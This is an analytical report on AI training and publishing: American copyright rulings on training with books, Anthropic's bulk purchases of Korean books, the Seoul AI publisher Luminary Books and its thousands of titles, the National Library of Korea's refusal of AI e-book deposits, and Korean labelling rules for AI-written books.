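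### American law on training with books

The legal question is whether copying books to train a model is fair use, the US exception that allows some copying of protected work without permission. The most expensive case so far is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors brought in 2024. The court ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but that downloading pirated copies was not (Hwang, 2026, *Were Korean authors' books used to train Claude?*). Anthropic had taken at least seven million books from two pirate libraries. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut them from their bindings, scanned them and thrown the paper away.

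Anthropic settled the claim over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and rejected arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works, at about $3,000 each. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), a news item from a company that sells writing software, dates the first payments, of about $2,203 a book, to the week of 23 November. Anthropic's stock market listing in November made the remaining $450 million due within 30 days.

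A pirated book ended up costing $3,000, enough to pay an xAI Writing Specialist for 75 hours at the original minimum rate. Under the ruling, a developer that buys a book pays the cover price once and owes the author nothing more for training on it.

Other courts may not agree, because a settlement sets no precedent and a district judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges. The case was also one of dozens. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors sued over the use of their books to train Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but accepted in principle the market dilution argument, which could help later plaintiffs. Under this argument, training can harm authors even if the model never repeats their sentences, because it lets people flood the market with competing books. The US Copyright Office has taken a similar position, while admitting that it is "uncharted territory". Its example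 was thousands of AI romances crowding out the human-written ones that the model had trained on.

Judge Chhabria said authors would need to prove that a model can produce substitutes for their books, that the substitutes compete in the same market, that they reduce sales, and that the outcome would be different if developers couldn't copy the books. Chakrabarty and his co-authors, including Jane Ginsburg, who teaches copyright law at Columbia, think their results bear on all four points. The results bear most directly on the last one. Fine-tuning differed from prompting mainly in that the model was trained specially on the author's books, and this training raised the share of general readers who preferred the AI passage from 57% to 70%. A 450-word passage is not yet a substitute for a novel, and the study has no evidence about sales.

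They also disagree with the judge about who is at risk. He expected an established author like Agatha Christie to lose few readers and worried about the unknown writer who might have become the next Christie. They reply that fine-tuning copies distinctive styles best. They propose treating the training of a general model more leniently than fine-tuning on one author's works to imitate that author, or making fair use depend on prominent disclosure that a machine wrote the result. The judge's distinction still seems sound to me in one respect, since people buy a new Christie partly because she wrote it, and the label experiments suggest that an imitation would lose some of that appeal.

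In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers sued xAI, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Perplexity, alleging that the companies had trained on pirated copies of their books. The accusation concerns how the companies obtained the books, the same issue that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

Text that a company commissions avoids the question if the company owns it, because infringement requires copying somebody else's work. An employer normally owns its employees' edits, and a contract can give it ownership of a freelancer's. Hiring writers therefore gives a developer some legal protection as well as the writers' judgment. The protection is limited because the edits improve a model that has already been pre-trained, and paying for them doesn't settle a claim about that earlier training. A specialist who pasted in pages from their own novel could also create a legal problem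 if a publisher held the rights.

### Korean books by the tonne

In October 2026 this dispute over AI training reached South Korea, where publishers had begun the year worrying about AI-written books. The Literature Translation Institute of Korea, a public body that promotes Korean writing abroad, found at least 21 books by Korean authors on the list of works in the Anthropic settlement, including three by the Nobel laureate Han Kang, four by Kim Young-ha and three by Shin Kyung-sook. It notified the authors and offered to support legal action if they needed it, Hwang reported.

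The books on the list are English translations, so the pirated sentences are the work of translators such as Deborah Smith as well as the novelists. A listed book qualifies for compensation, but EconoTimes' *Korean Authors' Books Appear on Anthropic Copyright Settlement List* (2026) points out that being listed doesn't prove Anthropic trained Claude on it.

Anthropic was meanwhile buying books in Korean, which the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo traced through shipping records. Its first report, published in Japanese as *AI企業が「図書ハンティング」…韓国語の書籍80トンがアンソロピックに渡る（1）*, described five purchases totalling about 80 tonnes between March 2025 and June 2026. The Korean wholesaler Woongjin Booxen shipped the books from Busan to ports on the American west coast. The buyer was Better World Books, which Anthropic had hired to obtain and deliver books.

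Two days later, 中央日報's *アンソロピックが購入した韓国語の書籍、さらに80トンあった* doubled the newspaper's estimate, giving a total of 165.69 tonnes of books, or about 410,000 copies if each weighs roughly 400 grams. That is equivalent to one copy of every new Korean title published over six or seven years, though the comparison doesn't establish which titles Anthropic has.

Woongjin Booxen confirmed to the news agency Newsis that it had signed a contract with Anthropic in 2024 and supplied books in 2025, but it declined to say how many. It said that it had thought the deal was ordinary book trading, since few people were thinking about AI training in 2024, and that it would make no more sales that might end up with AI companies. *美 AI업체 한국어책 대량 구입 시도, 왜?* (조, 2026) cites shipping records that include a delivery of 864 boxes in June 2026, later than the company's account suggests. No public reply from Anthropic to the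 Korean reports has been found.

Other buyers had less success. Kyobo Book Centre, a large bookstore chain, said that ten overseas companies had approached it since early 2026, each wanting single copies of about 100,000 titles. Many called themselves wholesalers, and some denied any connection with AI training but named data companies as the final recipients. Kyobo refused them all because it couldn't rule out AI training. The bookseller Yes24 met once with an American distributor that wanted used books in bulk, but the distributor then stopped replying (Lee, 2026, *Publishers seek safeguards over suspected AI book-buying spree*). Nobody has publicly identified the AI developers, if any, behind these requests.

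The Korean Publishers Association began a survey of suspicious orders. By 21 October more than 240 publishers and organisations and 702 authors, translators and other professionals had joined a separate appeal for fair compensation. Park Jung-in, a copyright specialist at Duksung Women's University, told Lee that authors have rights, but the main obstacle is that they can rarely find out whether a developer has used their work.

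In *AI 학습 자료와 저작권 논란*, 천 (2026), a columnist for the newspaper Busan Ilbo, makes the publishers' case, arguing that the price of a book covers owning and reading it but does not automatically include the right to train a commercial model on it. The *Bartz* ruling suggests otherwise for copying done in the United States, where these shipments went. Unless Korean publishers can win a licensing scheme or a change in the law, their main defence is to refuse suspicious orders, as Kyobo did. That will slow a developer down, but it can't stop anyone from buying the same books second-hand.

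## Luminary Books and its 9,000 titles in a year

Luminary Books, a publisher in Seoul, uses AI to write books. Engineers founded it in 2022, and it released about 9,000 titles in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *1 year, 1 publisher, 9,000 books*. The titles cover economics, the humanities, fashion, food and many other subjects. Kyobo's online store has sold both a Luminary book and a human author's book on Egyptian mythology.

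Luminary's books don't seem to have individual authors. King of Computer Media's *South Korea’s One-Person Publisher Uses AI to Release 9,000 Books Yearly* (2026) says they are credited to the "Luminary Books Educational Publishing Editorial Team". King of Computer Media, a Taiwanese technology site, is the only source found for this name. It also calls Luminary a one-person publisher, which is hard to reconcile with The Korea Times' account of several founders. Nobody has published the size of the staff.

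Luminary openly uses AI in writing and publishing, according to *It took me an hour to write a book with AI* (2026), which Dawn reprinted from the Korea Herald. No published account explains which models the company uses, how it picks its subjects, or whether anyone reads a book before it goes on sale.

### What 25 titles a day leaves for editing

Nine thousand titles a year is 36 per working day, assuming 250 working days a year. One person checking them all in eight-hour days would have about 13 minutes per book. The MFA writers in the editing experiments got through roughly 5,000 words in three hours, and at that pace 13 minutes is enough for fewer than 400 words.

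If a typical Luminary book has 20,000 words, which is short for a book, editing 9,000 of them in a year as carefully as the MFA writers did would take about 53 people working full time. If the books had only 5,000 words each, it would take 13. A proofreader who looks only for mistakes works faster, but just reading 20,000 words takes well over an hour, so about six people would have to read full time for the whole year. Luminary could employ that many, but its critics accuse it of publishing with minimal human involvement, and it has not responded by describing its checks.

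Generating the books takes far less labour. The Korea Herald's reporter used ChatGPT to make a 50-page children's book, including the cover, in about an hour with a handful of prompts. At that rate, four or five people could produce 9,000 such books in a year without automation, and a firm run by engineers has presumably automated a good deal of the work.

Amazon limits self-publishers on its Kindle platform to three titles a day, a rule it introduced in 2023 to curb low-quality AI books. That limit allows 1,095 titles a year, and Luminary released more than eight times as many.

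### Snowfox's ChatGPT book of 2023

Korea's first ChatGPT-written book took a week to make and had two editors. Snowfox Books published the self-help title *45 Ways to Find the Purpose of Life* on 22 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. Its chief executive, Seo Jin, supplied the plan and the table of contents, then asked ChatGPT for about 5,000 characters a chapter. ChatGPT wrote about 3,000 in English and only about 1,000 in Korean, so Snowfox used the English text and had another AI program translate it.

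ChatGPT produced the manuscript on 14 and 15 February. Snowfox checked the translation on the 16th and started printing on the 17th. The journalist Seo reported in *ChatGPT Wrote It and AI Translated It* that the writing took 30 hours and that both editors had reviewed the content. According to Asia Economy's interview with Seo Jin, *Emergence of AI Authors Brings Major Changes to Publishing Industry*, people made very few corrections, one of which was to make colloquial expressions consistently formal.

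Advance orders for the book exceeded the first printing, and within two days of publication Snowfox was printing 4,000 more copies. More than 50 news outlets had covered the book, so much of the demand probably came from curiosity. Snowfox promised to donate a 3% royalty to earthquake relief in Türkiye in ChatGPT's name. Seo Jin had no plans for another book by ChatGPT and doubted that readers would stay interested in books with an AI as their main or only author.

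A publisher making one such book a week would finish 52 in a year, so Luminary would have had to run more than 170 projects like Snowfox's at the same time to reach 9,000.

### 9,000 or 17,000

Bizhankook's *Over 150 'Click-and-Publish' AI Mass-Produced Books Registered in Public Libraries* reports that a firm it calls "Publisher A" published 17,000 books in 2025, far more than Luminary's 9,000 in a year. Most of them are e-books made with generative AI and carry the name "Editorial Department". That resembles the name on Luminary's books, and both publishers have published on food. But Bizhankook doesn't identify Publisher A, and no source has been found that does.

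If Publisher A is Luminary, the two figures may be counts of different things. Library Learning Space (2026), a library news site, summarised an announcement by the National Library of Korea about an AI publisher that releases 9,000 "types of books" a year, which sounds like a count of separate works. An ISBN identifies an edition, so the print and electronic versions of one work each need their own. If Luminary issued nearly every work in both forms, a count of editions would be roughly 17,000 or 18,000. This is a guess, because none of the reports explains how the books were counted.

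If Publisher A is another firm, the two companies together released about 26,000 books in 2025, and Luminary was not the largest producer. The National Library issues Korea's ISBNs, so it could probably settle the question by publishing a count for each firm. For now, 9,000 is the safer figure for Luminary because reports that name the company use it. If the figure were 17,000, the one person who checks every book would have about seven minutes for each.

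### Errors in the books

Reporters have found many faults in mass-produced AI books, but they have not tied any of them to Luminary by name. Bizhankook referred to the four publishers in its report by letters instead of names.

| Publisher | What it issued | Reported fault |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher A | A book on local food | Switches between two levels of formality |
| Publisher B, which borrowed its name from OpenAI | 100 books in one day, for a project called "100 People, 100 Books" | Most descriptions warn that web links supplied by ChatGPT may be wrong |
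| Publisher C | Self-help, song lyrics and stock market guides under one pen name | A self-help book is full of repetitive lines such as "I am a warrior full of pride!" |
| Publisher D, originally a publisher of study guides and computing books | A ChatGPT-written guide to food that goes with alcohol | Names the Korean company HiteJinro as the brewer of 1664 Blanc, a French beer |
| Unnamed, in The Korea Times | An AI translation of Homer's *Odyssey* | Contains "alppano", internet slang for "it's not my business" |

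The first fault is a mixture of verb endings, which in Korean show how formal a writer is being. "It is a book" ends in *-ida* in the plain style of most printed prose, and in *-imnida* in the polite style of a speech or news broadcast. Writers normally use one style throughout a text, so a Korean reader would notice the mixture in Publisher A's food book almost at once. Snowfox's lightly edited 2023 book had at least been checked for this kind of fault.

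The slang in the *Odyssey* is just as easy to notice. The wrong brewery is harder to notice, because the sentence may read well and an editor would have to look up the beer. Publisher D's guide also called tteokbokki, one of Korea's most familiar dishes, "spicy rice cakes", as an English menu might. The text could have been translated from English, as Snowfox's was, though Bizhankook offers no explanation. Bizhankook's English edition is a machine translation with a warning about errors, so the exact wording of these examples is uncertain.

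Reporters picked bad books and might not have noticed a well-made AI book. Nobody has published an assessment of a random sample of books from Luminary or any other firm. The examples therefore show that some publishers sell books without proper editing, but not how often this happens.

The best evidence about Luminary's own books is that the National Library rejected 395 of the company's e-books as too short, repetitive or compiled from public material. King of Computer Media also reports unnatural phrasing and pictures almost unrelated to the text, but it seems to have misapplied to Luminary a Korea Times passage about AI-generated books in general.

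Public libraries have spent public money on some of the mass-produced books. Bizhankook searched a service that covers libraries nationwide and found at least 150 titles, most of them acquired because a reader had requested them. A library in Seoul bought an e-book from Publisher A for this reason. Its rules let it refuse requests for suggestive or expensive books, among others, but did not mention AI. A staff member said that refusing a book for a reason not in the rules could bring complaints of censorship.

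Librarians chose some of the books themselves. In 2023, six libraries bought Publisher B's book on plants as part of their regular purchases. Staff often see only a title and a short description before they order. An official at another library in Seoul said one or two librarians have to screen tens of thousands of books a year. The number of AI books in libraries is probably well above 150, since Bizhankook also found many from self-publishing services and could not measure the total.

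### How much of the growth comes from AI

The National Library issued 419,534 ISBNs in 2025, up 13.5% from 369,628 the year before. Annual growth had averaged about 2% over the previous five years, and Dawn reports that the 2025 increase was the first in double digits since records began. AI is the obvious candidate to explain the jump.

Luminary alone can't account for the rise in ISBNs. If growth had stayed at 2%, the library would have issued about 377,000, roughly 42,500 fewer than it did. Luminary's 9,000 titles would make up 21% of that difference with one ISBN each, or 42% with two. These are upper limits, because any books Luminary published in 2024 are already in the earlier total. The rest came from other publishers, and no count shows how many of their books were written with AI.

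An ISBN total is also a poor measure of how many new works were published. The Korean Publishers Association, which counts the books that publishers submit to it, recorded 64,306 titles in 2024, about a sixth of the number of ISBNs issued that year. They came from 5,911 publishers, an average of about 11 titles each. Luminary released more than 800 times that average, though the association's count may leave out many e-books.

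The association's figures go back further and show an increase that began long before chatbots.

| What was counted | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New titles submitted to the association | 47,589 (2014) | 64,306 (2024) | +35% |
| Registered publishers | 47,226 (2014) | 81,161 (2024) | +72% |
| Publishers that submitted a book | 8,975 (2022) | 5,911 (2024) | −34% |
| One-person publishers | 5,580 (2019) | 6,800 (2023) | +22% |

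The number of new titles had already reached 61,181 by 2022, so about four-fifths of the ten-year rise came before ChatGPT had been available for a full year. Asia Economy's *Book Publishing Becomes Like Printing Business Cards... More Authors, Fewer Copies* (2025) gives other reasons for the rise. Demand for a new book used to last about six months and now often ends in less than three, so publishers print fewer copies of more titles. Crowdfunding and social media have also made it easier for small publishers to find buyers.

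Many people also publish a book as a kind of business card. Some firms will print whatever a customer brings them, and the author typically buys between a third and half of the first printing to hand out. Such books were already known for being published regardless of content, and AI makes them easier to write.

The Korea Times partly credits AI for the growth in one-person publishers from 2019 to 2023, but ChatGPT existed for only the last 13 months of that period. The figure, from the Publication Industry Promotion Agency of Korea, may also include firms that publish nothing. A person in the industry quoted by Asia Economy said that many one-person publishers in the association's register are inactive.

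The evidence for AI's role is therefore mainly the jump in 2025 and the firms whose output would be impossible without it. Luminary is one such firm, and The Korea Times found others, all small, unknown publishers that each issue more than 100 books in a single month.

### Luminary's defence

Luminary told The Korea Times in February 2026 that AI-generated content is an inevitable trend and that AI is "a useful tool for enhancing productivity and quality" in many industries, including publishing. It said that many authors already use AI, and that some bestsellers from established publishers appear to contain text written largely by AI.

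An official of the Korean Publishers Association confirmed part of this in Bizhankook's *Kyobo Book Centre Scales Back Revised 'AI Book Prevention' Terms*. The official said that today's e-books may have AI-made covers, illustrations or tables of contents, and that some publishers use AI to copy-edit or write manuscripts. The official was objecting to a bookseller's vague restrictions on AI books and had no obvious reason to help Luminary. Snowfox encourages its editors to use AI to proofread and find repetition.

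The claim about bestsellers is harder to assess because the Korea Times' account of the statement includes no titles or evidence. AI detectors might help in some cases, but they missed nearly all the passages by fine-tuned models in Chakrabarty's experiment with authors' books.

Critics' main complaint is that Luminary publishes thousands of books with hardly any human work and uses the payments for library deposits as a source of income. Even if Luminary is right about the bestsellers, its comparison doesn't answer that complaint. Many people have chosen to buy a bestseller, and an editor at an established publisher has normally read it. Luminary could respond by describing who checks its books or by publishing its sales, but its statement, as reported, does neither.

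### New writers and unchecked manuscripts

Seo Jin of Snowfox makes a better case for AI in publishing. People with good ideas but little writing skill can now finish a book. The Korean news outlet Edaily reported in January 2026 that homemakers and high school students had done so. Seo Jin told the Korea Herald that AI had greatly increased the number of manuscripts publishers receive. This matters most to small firms, which have often struggled to find enough good material.

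Choi Ah-young, who runs the independent publisher Calm Down Library, sees the same manuscripts as a burden. She belongs to a group chat of about 2,000 publishers, where editors regularly describe authors who submit work largely completed with AI. An editor signs a contract because the author's ideas seem valuable, then finds unverified AI-generated information in the manuscript. Editors can send some of these manuscripts back for revision, but Choi said others can't be fixed because the author "never had the ability to write the book".

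This is a serious objection to the idea that AI removes the need for skill. When an editor queries a false statement that a chatbot wrote, an author who knows the subject can correct it, but one who relied on the chatbot for the knowledge can only ask it again. The editor then has to do the research. The publisher spends less on writing but more on fact-checking, unless it skips the fact-checking.

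Publishers could still accept some books written with AI. A hypothetical retired nurse with 40 years of experience and clumsy prose might write a useful book with a chatbot and check every line. Choi objects to authors who can't do that, and a publisher could screen for them by asking each author to explain or revise a chapter before signing a contract.

Some foreign publishers now forbid AI translation in their contracts, Choi said. A Korean publisher that ignored such a clause could lose the right to sell the book.

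Seo Jin expects the flood of poor books to eventually help careful publishers, because readers will become choosier and want "something more than what they can get by asking ChatGPT". Kim Tae-gyun, who owns the science publisher Cocoon Books, believes that the books people need to read will have a human presence. Both sell edited books, so they have an interest in this being true. Their prediction is more likely to hold for readers who can inspect a book before buying it than for those who order an e-book based on its title and cover, especially if they can't tell who made it.

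### Since February 2026

There are no known reports of what Luminary has done since its February statement, and nobody has published a count of its titles for 2026. In the latest relevant news, Asia Economy's *Deposit of Mass-Produced AI Books Curbed* reported in May that an amendment had given the National Library clear legal grounds to refuse mass-produced AI books. If the critics are right about where Luminary's money came from, the amendment makes such books less profitable to produce.

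## The National Library of Korea's refusal and the change in the law

South Korean publishers must give copies of every new book to two libraries and can claim payment for one copy. Critics say Luminary Books made a business of collecting these payments. No source gives the amount it received, but the rules and published totals limit what that amount could have been.

### What publishers submit and what they receive

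The National Library of Korea's *국립중앙도서관 납본 수집 지침* (2022), a guideline on collecting deposits, quotes the relevant parts of the Library Act and its enforcement decree. A commercial publisher goes through four steps:

1. The publisher obtains an ISBN from the National Library. Under the 2022 rules, an e-book without an ISBN was exempt.
2. Within 30 days of publication, it submits two copies of a printed book. For an e-book, one file is enough if the publisher lets the library copy it for preservation. Otherwise it submits two.
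3. If the book is for sale, the publisher can claim compensation. The library pays the list price of the copy that readers will use.
4. The library checks the book, adds it to the collection and pays.

The National Assembly Library, which serves the country's parliament, collects books under a separate law. Kim and Oh explain in *A Study on Improving Methods of Legal Deposit and Compensation of Books* that both laws require fair compensation, so a publisher can claim it from each library. The National Library also collects the print and electronic editions of a work separately, even if their contents are identical.

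Depositing an e-book takes little effort. According to the National Library of Korea's instructions for publishers, *전자책 납본 등록 안내*, the publisher logs in, picks the ISBN from a list, checks the details and uploads a PDF or EPUB file. If the publisher asks for compensation, the form fills in the list price automatically.

### How one copy per title becomes an income

For an ordinary publisher, the payment is worth one extra sale, which hardly matters for a book that sells 2,000 copies. It matters much more to a firm whose books cost almost nothing to make and sell badly, because the payment depends on the number of titles, not on how well they sell.

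The table shows a hypothetical firm that, like Luminary, publishes 9,000 titles a year. The firm lists every title at 10,000 won, and the libraries accept them all. The dollar amounts use a rounded exchange rate of 1,400 won to the dollar.

| What the firm deposits | Yearly income at 10,000 won a title | Cover price needed to collect $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| E-books, National Library only | 90 million won ($64,000) | 155,600 won |
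| E-books, both libraries | 180 million won ($129,000) | 77,800 won |
| E-books and printed books, both libraries | 360 million won ($257,000), less printing costs | 38,900 won |

Publishers set their own list prices, so a firm could raise its income by charging more for each book. If a price is far above that of similar books, the library can ask for contracts, production costs or proof of sales, and a review committee can approve a lower payment or send the book back. But these checks were designed for overpriced books, so the library has no reason to use them when a firm charges normal prices for thousands of books.

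### Testing the million-dollar claim

The National Library began accepting e-book deposits in 2016 and paid publishers 12.1 million won in the first five months. In 2024 it paid 262.7 million won, according to The Korea Times. That is about nine times as much per month, and enough to buy about 26,000 e-books at 10,000 won each. It is unknown how much of the rise came from AI. The payments would probably have grown anyway as more publishers learned of the new scheme, and Luminary did not release its 9,000 titles until after 2024.

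A heading on King of Computer Media's site reads "Raking in Over $1 Million in Subsidies", but the article gives no source or calculation for the sum it attributes to Luminary. A million dollars is 1.4 billion won, more than five times what the National Library paid all publishers for e-books in 2024. Luminary could also have claimed for printed books and from the National Assembly Library, and the National Library's e-book total for 2025 may be much higher. Even so, to reach $1 million with all four payments for each of its 9,000 titles, Luminary would have needed an average cover price of nearly 39,000 won. The National Library also refused hundreds of Luminary's e-books in 2025.

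The site may have confused two currencies. It is Taiwanese, its English article comes from a Chinese original, and it converts the Korean totals into Taiwan dollars. At the site's exchange rate, a million Taiwan dollars is about 47 million won, or $33,000. Luminary could have collected that much from the National Library alone if the library had accepted about half of Luminary's titles at 10,000 won each. The smaller sum is therefore possible, though there is no evidence for it either.

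### The 395 refusals

On 4 February 2026 the National Library announced that it had refused books from an AI publisher, the first time it had turned down AI publications, Library Learning Space reported. According to The Korea Times, the library refused 395 e-books that the publisher, Luminary, had submitted between July and September 2025.

The library did not mention AI in its three reasons (shortness, repetition and reuse of public material), which all resemble exclusions in the 2022 guideline for printed books. That guideline normally requires at least 50 pages. It excludes works that copy or rearrange the same content to add length, and works that reprint government documents or websites under a new cover with little original content. E-books have their own rules, the National Library of Korea's *국립중앙도서관 온라인 자료 납본․수집 지침* (2022), but the library's reasons are so similar to the print exclusions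 that it probably applied much the same test.

These standards are low. The 50-page children's book that the Korea Herald's reporter made with ChatGPT in an hour would have been just long enough.

The library also refused only part of Luminary's output. Luminary publishes 9,000 titles a year, or about 2,250 in an average quarter, and the 395 refused books are less than a fifth of that. No report explains whether the library accepted the others or Luminary never submitted them. At 10,000 won a book, the refusal would have saved the library just under four million won (about $2,800), so it mattered mainly as a warning to other firms.

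The library also said it would inspect deposits more closely when a publisher obtains more ISBNs than average, Asia Economy reported. This is a practical start because the library can count ISBNs without working out who wrote the books. But large, careful publishers also obtain more ISBNs than average, so the library can use a high count only to choose which deposits to inspect.

### The amendment of 7 May 2026

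The National Assembly passed an amendment to the Library Act on Thursday 7 May 2026. Library Learning Space (2026) gives Monday as the day of the vote, which must be a mistake. The Asia Business Daily's *Photography Promotion Act Passes National Assembly Plenary Session* supports the Thursday date, reporting that the culture ministry announced on 7 May that the Assembly had passed another law in a plenary session.

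The amendment had support from both main parties. Lee Hak-young and Lim Oh-kyeong of the Democratic Party and Cho Eun-hee of the People Power Party had each introduced a bill. The chair of the Assembly's culture committee drew up a single bill to replace all three, and the committee passed it in March.

Asia Economy, which gives the fullest press account of the change in the law, reports that the director of the National Library may refuse a deposit that has little preservation value, or change the number of copies the publisher must submit. The Library Materials Review Committee must consider the case first. The state can also recover compensation that a publisher obtained improperly.

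Library Learning Space describes the power to refuse more narrowly, as applying to AI-generated publications. Under that description, the library would have to establish that AI had generated a book before refusing it, whereas under Asia Economy's it would only have to show that the book isn't worth preserving. Asia Economy's account is probably closer to the law, because it is more detailed and fits the reasons the library gave in February, but confirming this would require the wording of the statute.

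Even before the law changed, the library's 2022 guideline let it send back books that it judged to have no preservation value. But the Library Act required anyone who published a book to deposit it, and a publisher could have argued that an internal guideline did not release the library from its own obligations. In 2016, Kim and Oh examined court rulings on deposit and the legality of refusing books, and recommended clearer rules on compensation. Ten years later, the amendment gives refusals a basis in the Act itself.

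Recovering payments is potentially a bigger change, but its scope is unclear. The press accounts do not define "improperly" or say whether the state can reclaim money it paid before the amendment. If a firm openly submitted AI books at ordinary prices and the library accepted them, the firm could reasonably say that any mistake was the library's.

The committee's workload could also be a problem. At ten minutes a title, reviewing 9,000 books would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person. The committee could save most of that time by judging each batch of a publisher's books by a sample, but it might then refuse some good ones. None of the press accounts explains which method it will use, or whether a publisher can appeal.

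### Whether the amendment is in force

A revised Library Act was due to take effect on 3 December 2026, according to Kim (2026), in *UCI 웹툰·웹소설, 12월부터 국립중앙도서관에 의무 납본*, and The Asia Business Daily's *Webtoons and Web Novels to Be Preserved by the State*. Kim reports that the act extends compulsory deposit to webtoons (comics made for reading on a phone) and web novels that have a UCI, an identification code for digital content. Neither article mentions AI books or the vote in May.

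The power to refuse AI books may also have started on 3 December. Many Korean laws take effect six months after the government promulgates them, so that date would fit a law promulgated in early June, a few weeks after the vote. It would fit equally well with a different amendment promulgated in December 2025 with a year's delay. So it is not certain that the National Library can use its new powers yet, although it refused the 395 e-books without them.

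The extension to web fiction could create the same problem. By the end of May 2026, the library had issued 887,522 codes for 5,355 webtoons and 14,248 web novels, an average of about 45 per work, so most of the codes must identify single episodes. As of June, the library had not yet decided how much to pay for them. At a hypothetical 100 won per code, the codes already issued would cost almost 89 million won, a third of the 2024 total for e-books. A program can generate a web novel's next episode at least as easily as a book, so paying per work would be safer than paying per episode.

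### Books that public libraries bought

Public libraries buy their books, so neither the refusal nor the amendment prevents them from stocking mass-produced AI titles. Bizhankook found at least 150 such titles, most of which readers had requested.

A library in North Chungcheong Province bought the repetitive self-help book about a proud warrior at a reader's request, and said it had no clear basis for refusing. The Seoul library that feared complaints of censorship also cited the e-book's availability through a bookseller's service. But booksellers list what they hope to sell, so a listing doesn't guarantee quality.

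The fear of complaints is understandable. A librarian who turns down a request has to give the taxpayer who made it a reason, and that reason must hold for other books too. AI authorship would be a poor reason, because the librarian usually couldn't prove it.

Still, declining to buy a book is very different from suppressing it, because readers can buy it elsewhere and no library can afford everything people request. Libraries could add exclusions for books that are repetitive, contain obvious errors or have not been edited. These exclusions would apply equally to human authors and would not depend on the opinions in a book. Kim Jong-sung, who teaches library science at Keimyung University, recommends that libraries revise their guidelines and strengthen their own selection, because overworked librarians have come to depend on bookstores.

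An official at one Seoul library said it was considering moving the AI books already on its shelves to storage or discarding them. Removing a book looks more like censorship than choosing not to buy it, so a library that removes books has more need to give its reasons in writing.

### Whether a national library should keep everything

The National Library, by contrast, aims to collect publications comprehensively and preserve them permanently, according to its guideline. Kim and Oh define legal deposit as covering all publications in a country. The library treats its collection partly as a record of publishing trends. Its guideline excludes most books that readers fill in themselves, but staff may accept colouring books because they reflect their times.

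By that standard, the AI books of 2025 have a good claim to be preserved. A historian who wants to know how AI changed publishing will need to see the bad books as well as the good ones. A library can also misjudge what is worth preserving, and nobody may notice for decades. It is uncomfortable for a state institution to decide which books future readers will not need.

The library has never kept everything, though. Its guideline excludes diaries, sticker books, advertising and exam questions without answers. Its electronic collection also has gaps unrelated to AI. *Analysis of the Status of Legal Deposit and Acquisition of Electronic Publications* (Kim, Jung and Kim, 2023) found that only 41.74% of the electronic publications collected from 2020 to 2022 came through deposit. Most of the rest came from active collecting, and some e-books with ISBNs were never deposited. Pursuing those e-books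 might improve the historical record more than accepting thousands of very similar AI books.

The incentive that compensation creates is a stronger reason for refusal than the cost. Someone who can generate a book for almost nothing profits on every title the library accepts, so submissions could keep rising until the library stops paying. The cost itself has been small, since e-books need almost no shelf space and the National Library's e-book compensation for all of 2024 came to about $188,000.

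The abuse comes from the library paying for books, which the argument for a complete record doesn't require. Ideally the library would keep the files, or a representative sample, and pay nothing. The Library Act makes that difficult because it requires fair compensation when a book is for sale. The new power to change the number of copies might help with printed books. The library pays for the copy that readers use, so if it took only the preservation copy, it would apparently owe nothing. No report suggests that it plans to do this.

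Abolishing compensation altogether would punish publishers who have done nothing wrong, though it would be simpler. Kim Tae-gyun of Cocoon Books told The Korea Times that the payments may not seem large, but losing the system entirely could damage the industry's finances.

Even if the library is entitled to refuse AI books, it has no reliable way to identify them. AI detectors miss too much, and a false accusation could harm an honest author. The reasons the library used in February avoid this problem because anyone can check a book's length or find the repeated passages. They also apply equally to books written by people and by machines, and a person who pads a book with repeated chapters has no better claim to the money than someone who uses AI.

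But such a test catches only the crudest books. The guide that said a Korean company brewed a French beer might have been long, varied and original enough to pass. As models improve, fewer AI books will be short or repetitive, and the library will have to rely more on the vaguer idea of preservation value.

Asia Economy expects the criteria to consider how much planning, editing and checking people did, as well as the value of the information. That would be fairer than a ban, since it would protect the hypothetical nurse who checks every line of a book she wrote with a chatbot. The library would also need to know how each book was made. Librarians can't learn that from the finished text, so they would have to ask the publisher and have some way to check the answer.

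## Rules for labelling AI-written books in Korea

No Korean law clearly obliges a publisher to tell readers that AI wrote a book. The Library Act lets the National Library turn some of these books away, but the publisher can still sell them, and buyers learn nothing from the refusal. South Korea's general law on AI, in force since 22 January 2026, places a labelling duty on companies that supply AI tools, but a publisher that only uses those tools seems to be exempt. Booksellers and publishers have therefore begun to write their own rules, which treat the same book quite differently.

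### What the AI Basic Act requires

The law is usually called the AI Basic Act. Its duties apply to "AI business operators", and the Korean law firm Shin & Kim explains that there are two kinds. Developers build AI systems and provide them to others, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Other operators use a developer's system to offer an AI product or service of their own, such as the writing service run by the Korean company Wrtn Technologies. Article 31 of the Act gives operators three duties:

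1. They must tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI.
2. They must label the output as AI-generated, in a form that either people or machines can read. If only machines can read the label, the operator must also tell the user at least once in writing or speech.
3. They must clearly mark sound, images and video that people could mistake for reality. In an artistic or creative work, they may do this in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment.

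Only the first two matter for the text of a book. A notice on the screen is enough while the text stays inside a chatbot. Once the text is exported as a file, the operator must put the label in the document's header or in its metadata, the hidden information stored with the file.

If a publisher has ChatGPT write a guide to Egyptian mythology and downloads it, OpenAI has to label the file, because the Act also covers foreign companies with users in Korea. When the publisher copies the text into its own page layout, the label in the file's header and metadata is left behind. The label can legally be lost this way before publication because, as Shin & Kim point out, the Act provides no basis for penalising anyone except an AI business operator for removing a mark during distribution.

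### Whether publishers are really outside it

The best evidence that publishers are exempt is how the science ministry's guidelines treat film companies. They classify a company that puts AI-generated effects into a film as a "user" of AI, with no duty to label anything. The streaming platform that shows the film and a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora have no duty either. A publisher that prints AI-generated text is in much the same position as the film company, and a bookseller in much the same position as the platform.

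The lawyer Jung Ho-sun gave games companies similar advice in August, according to iNews24's *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?* (2026). Jung said a studio that uses a commercial AI tool internally, for example to write quest text, may count as only a user. If the studio builds the AI into the game so that characters talk to players, it becomes an operator and has to tell players that it uses AI.

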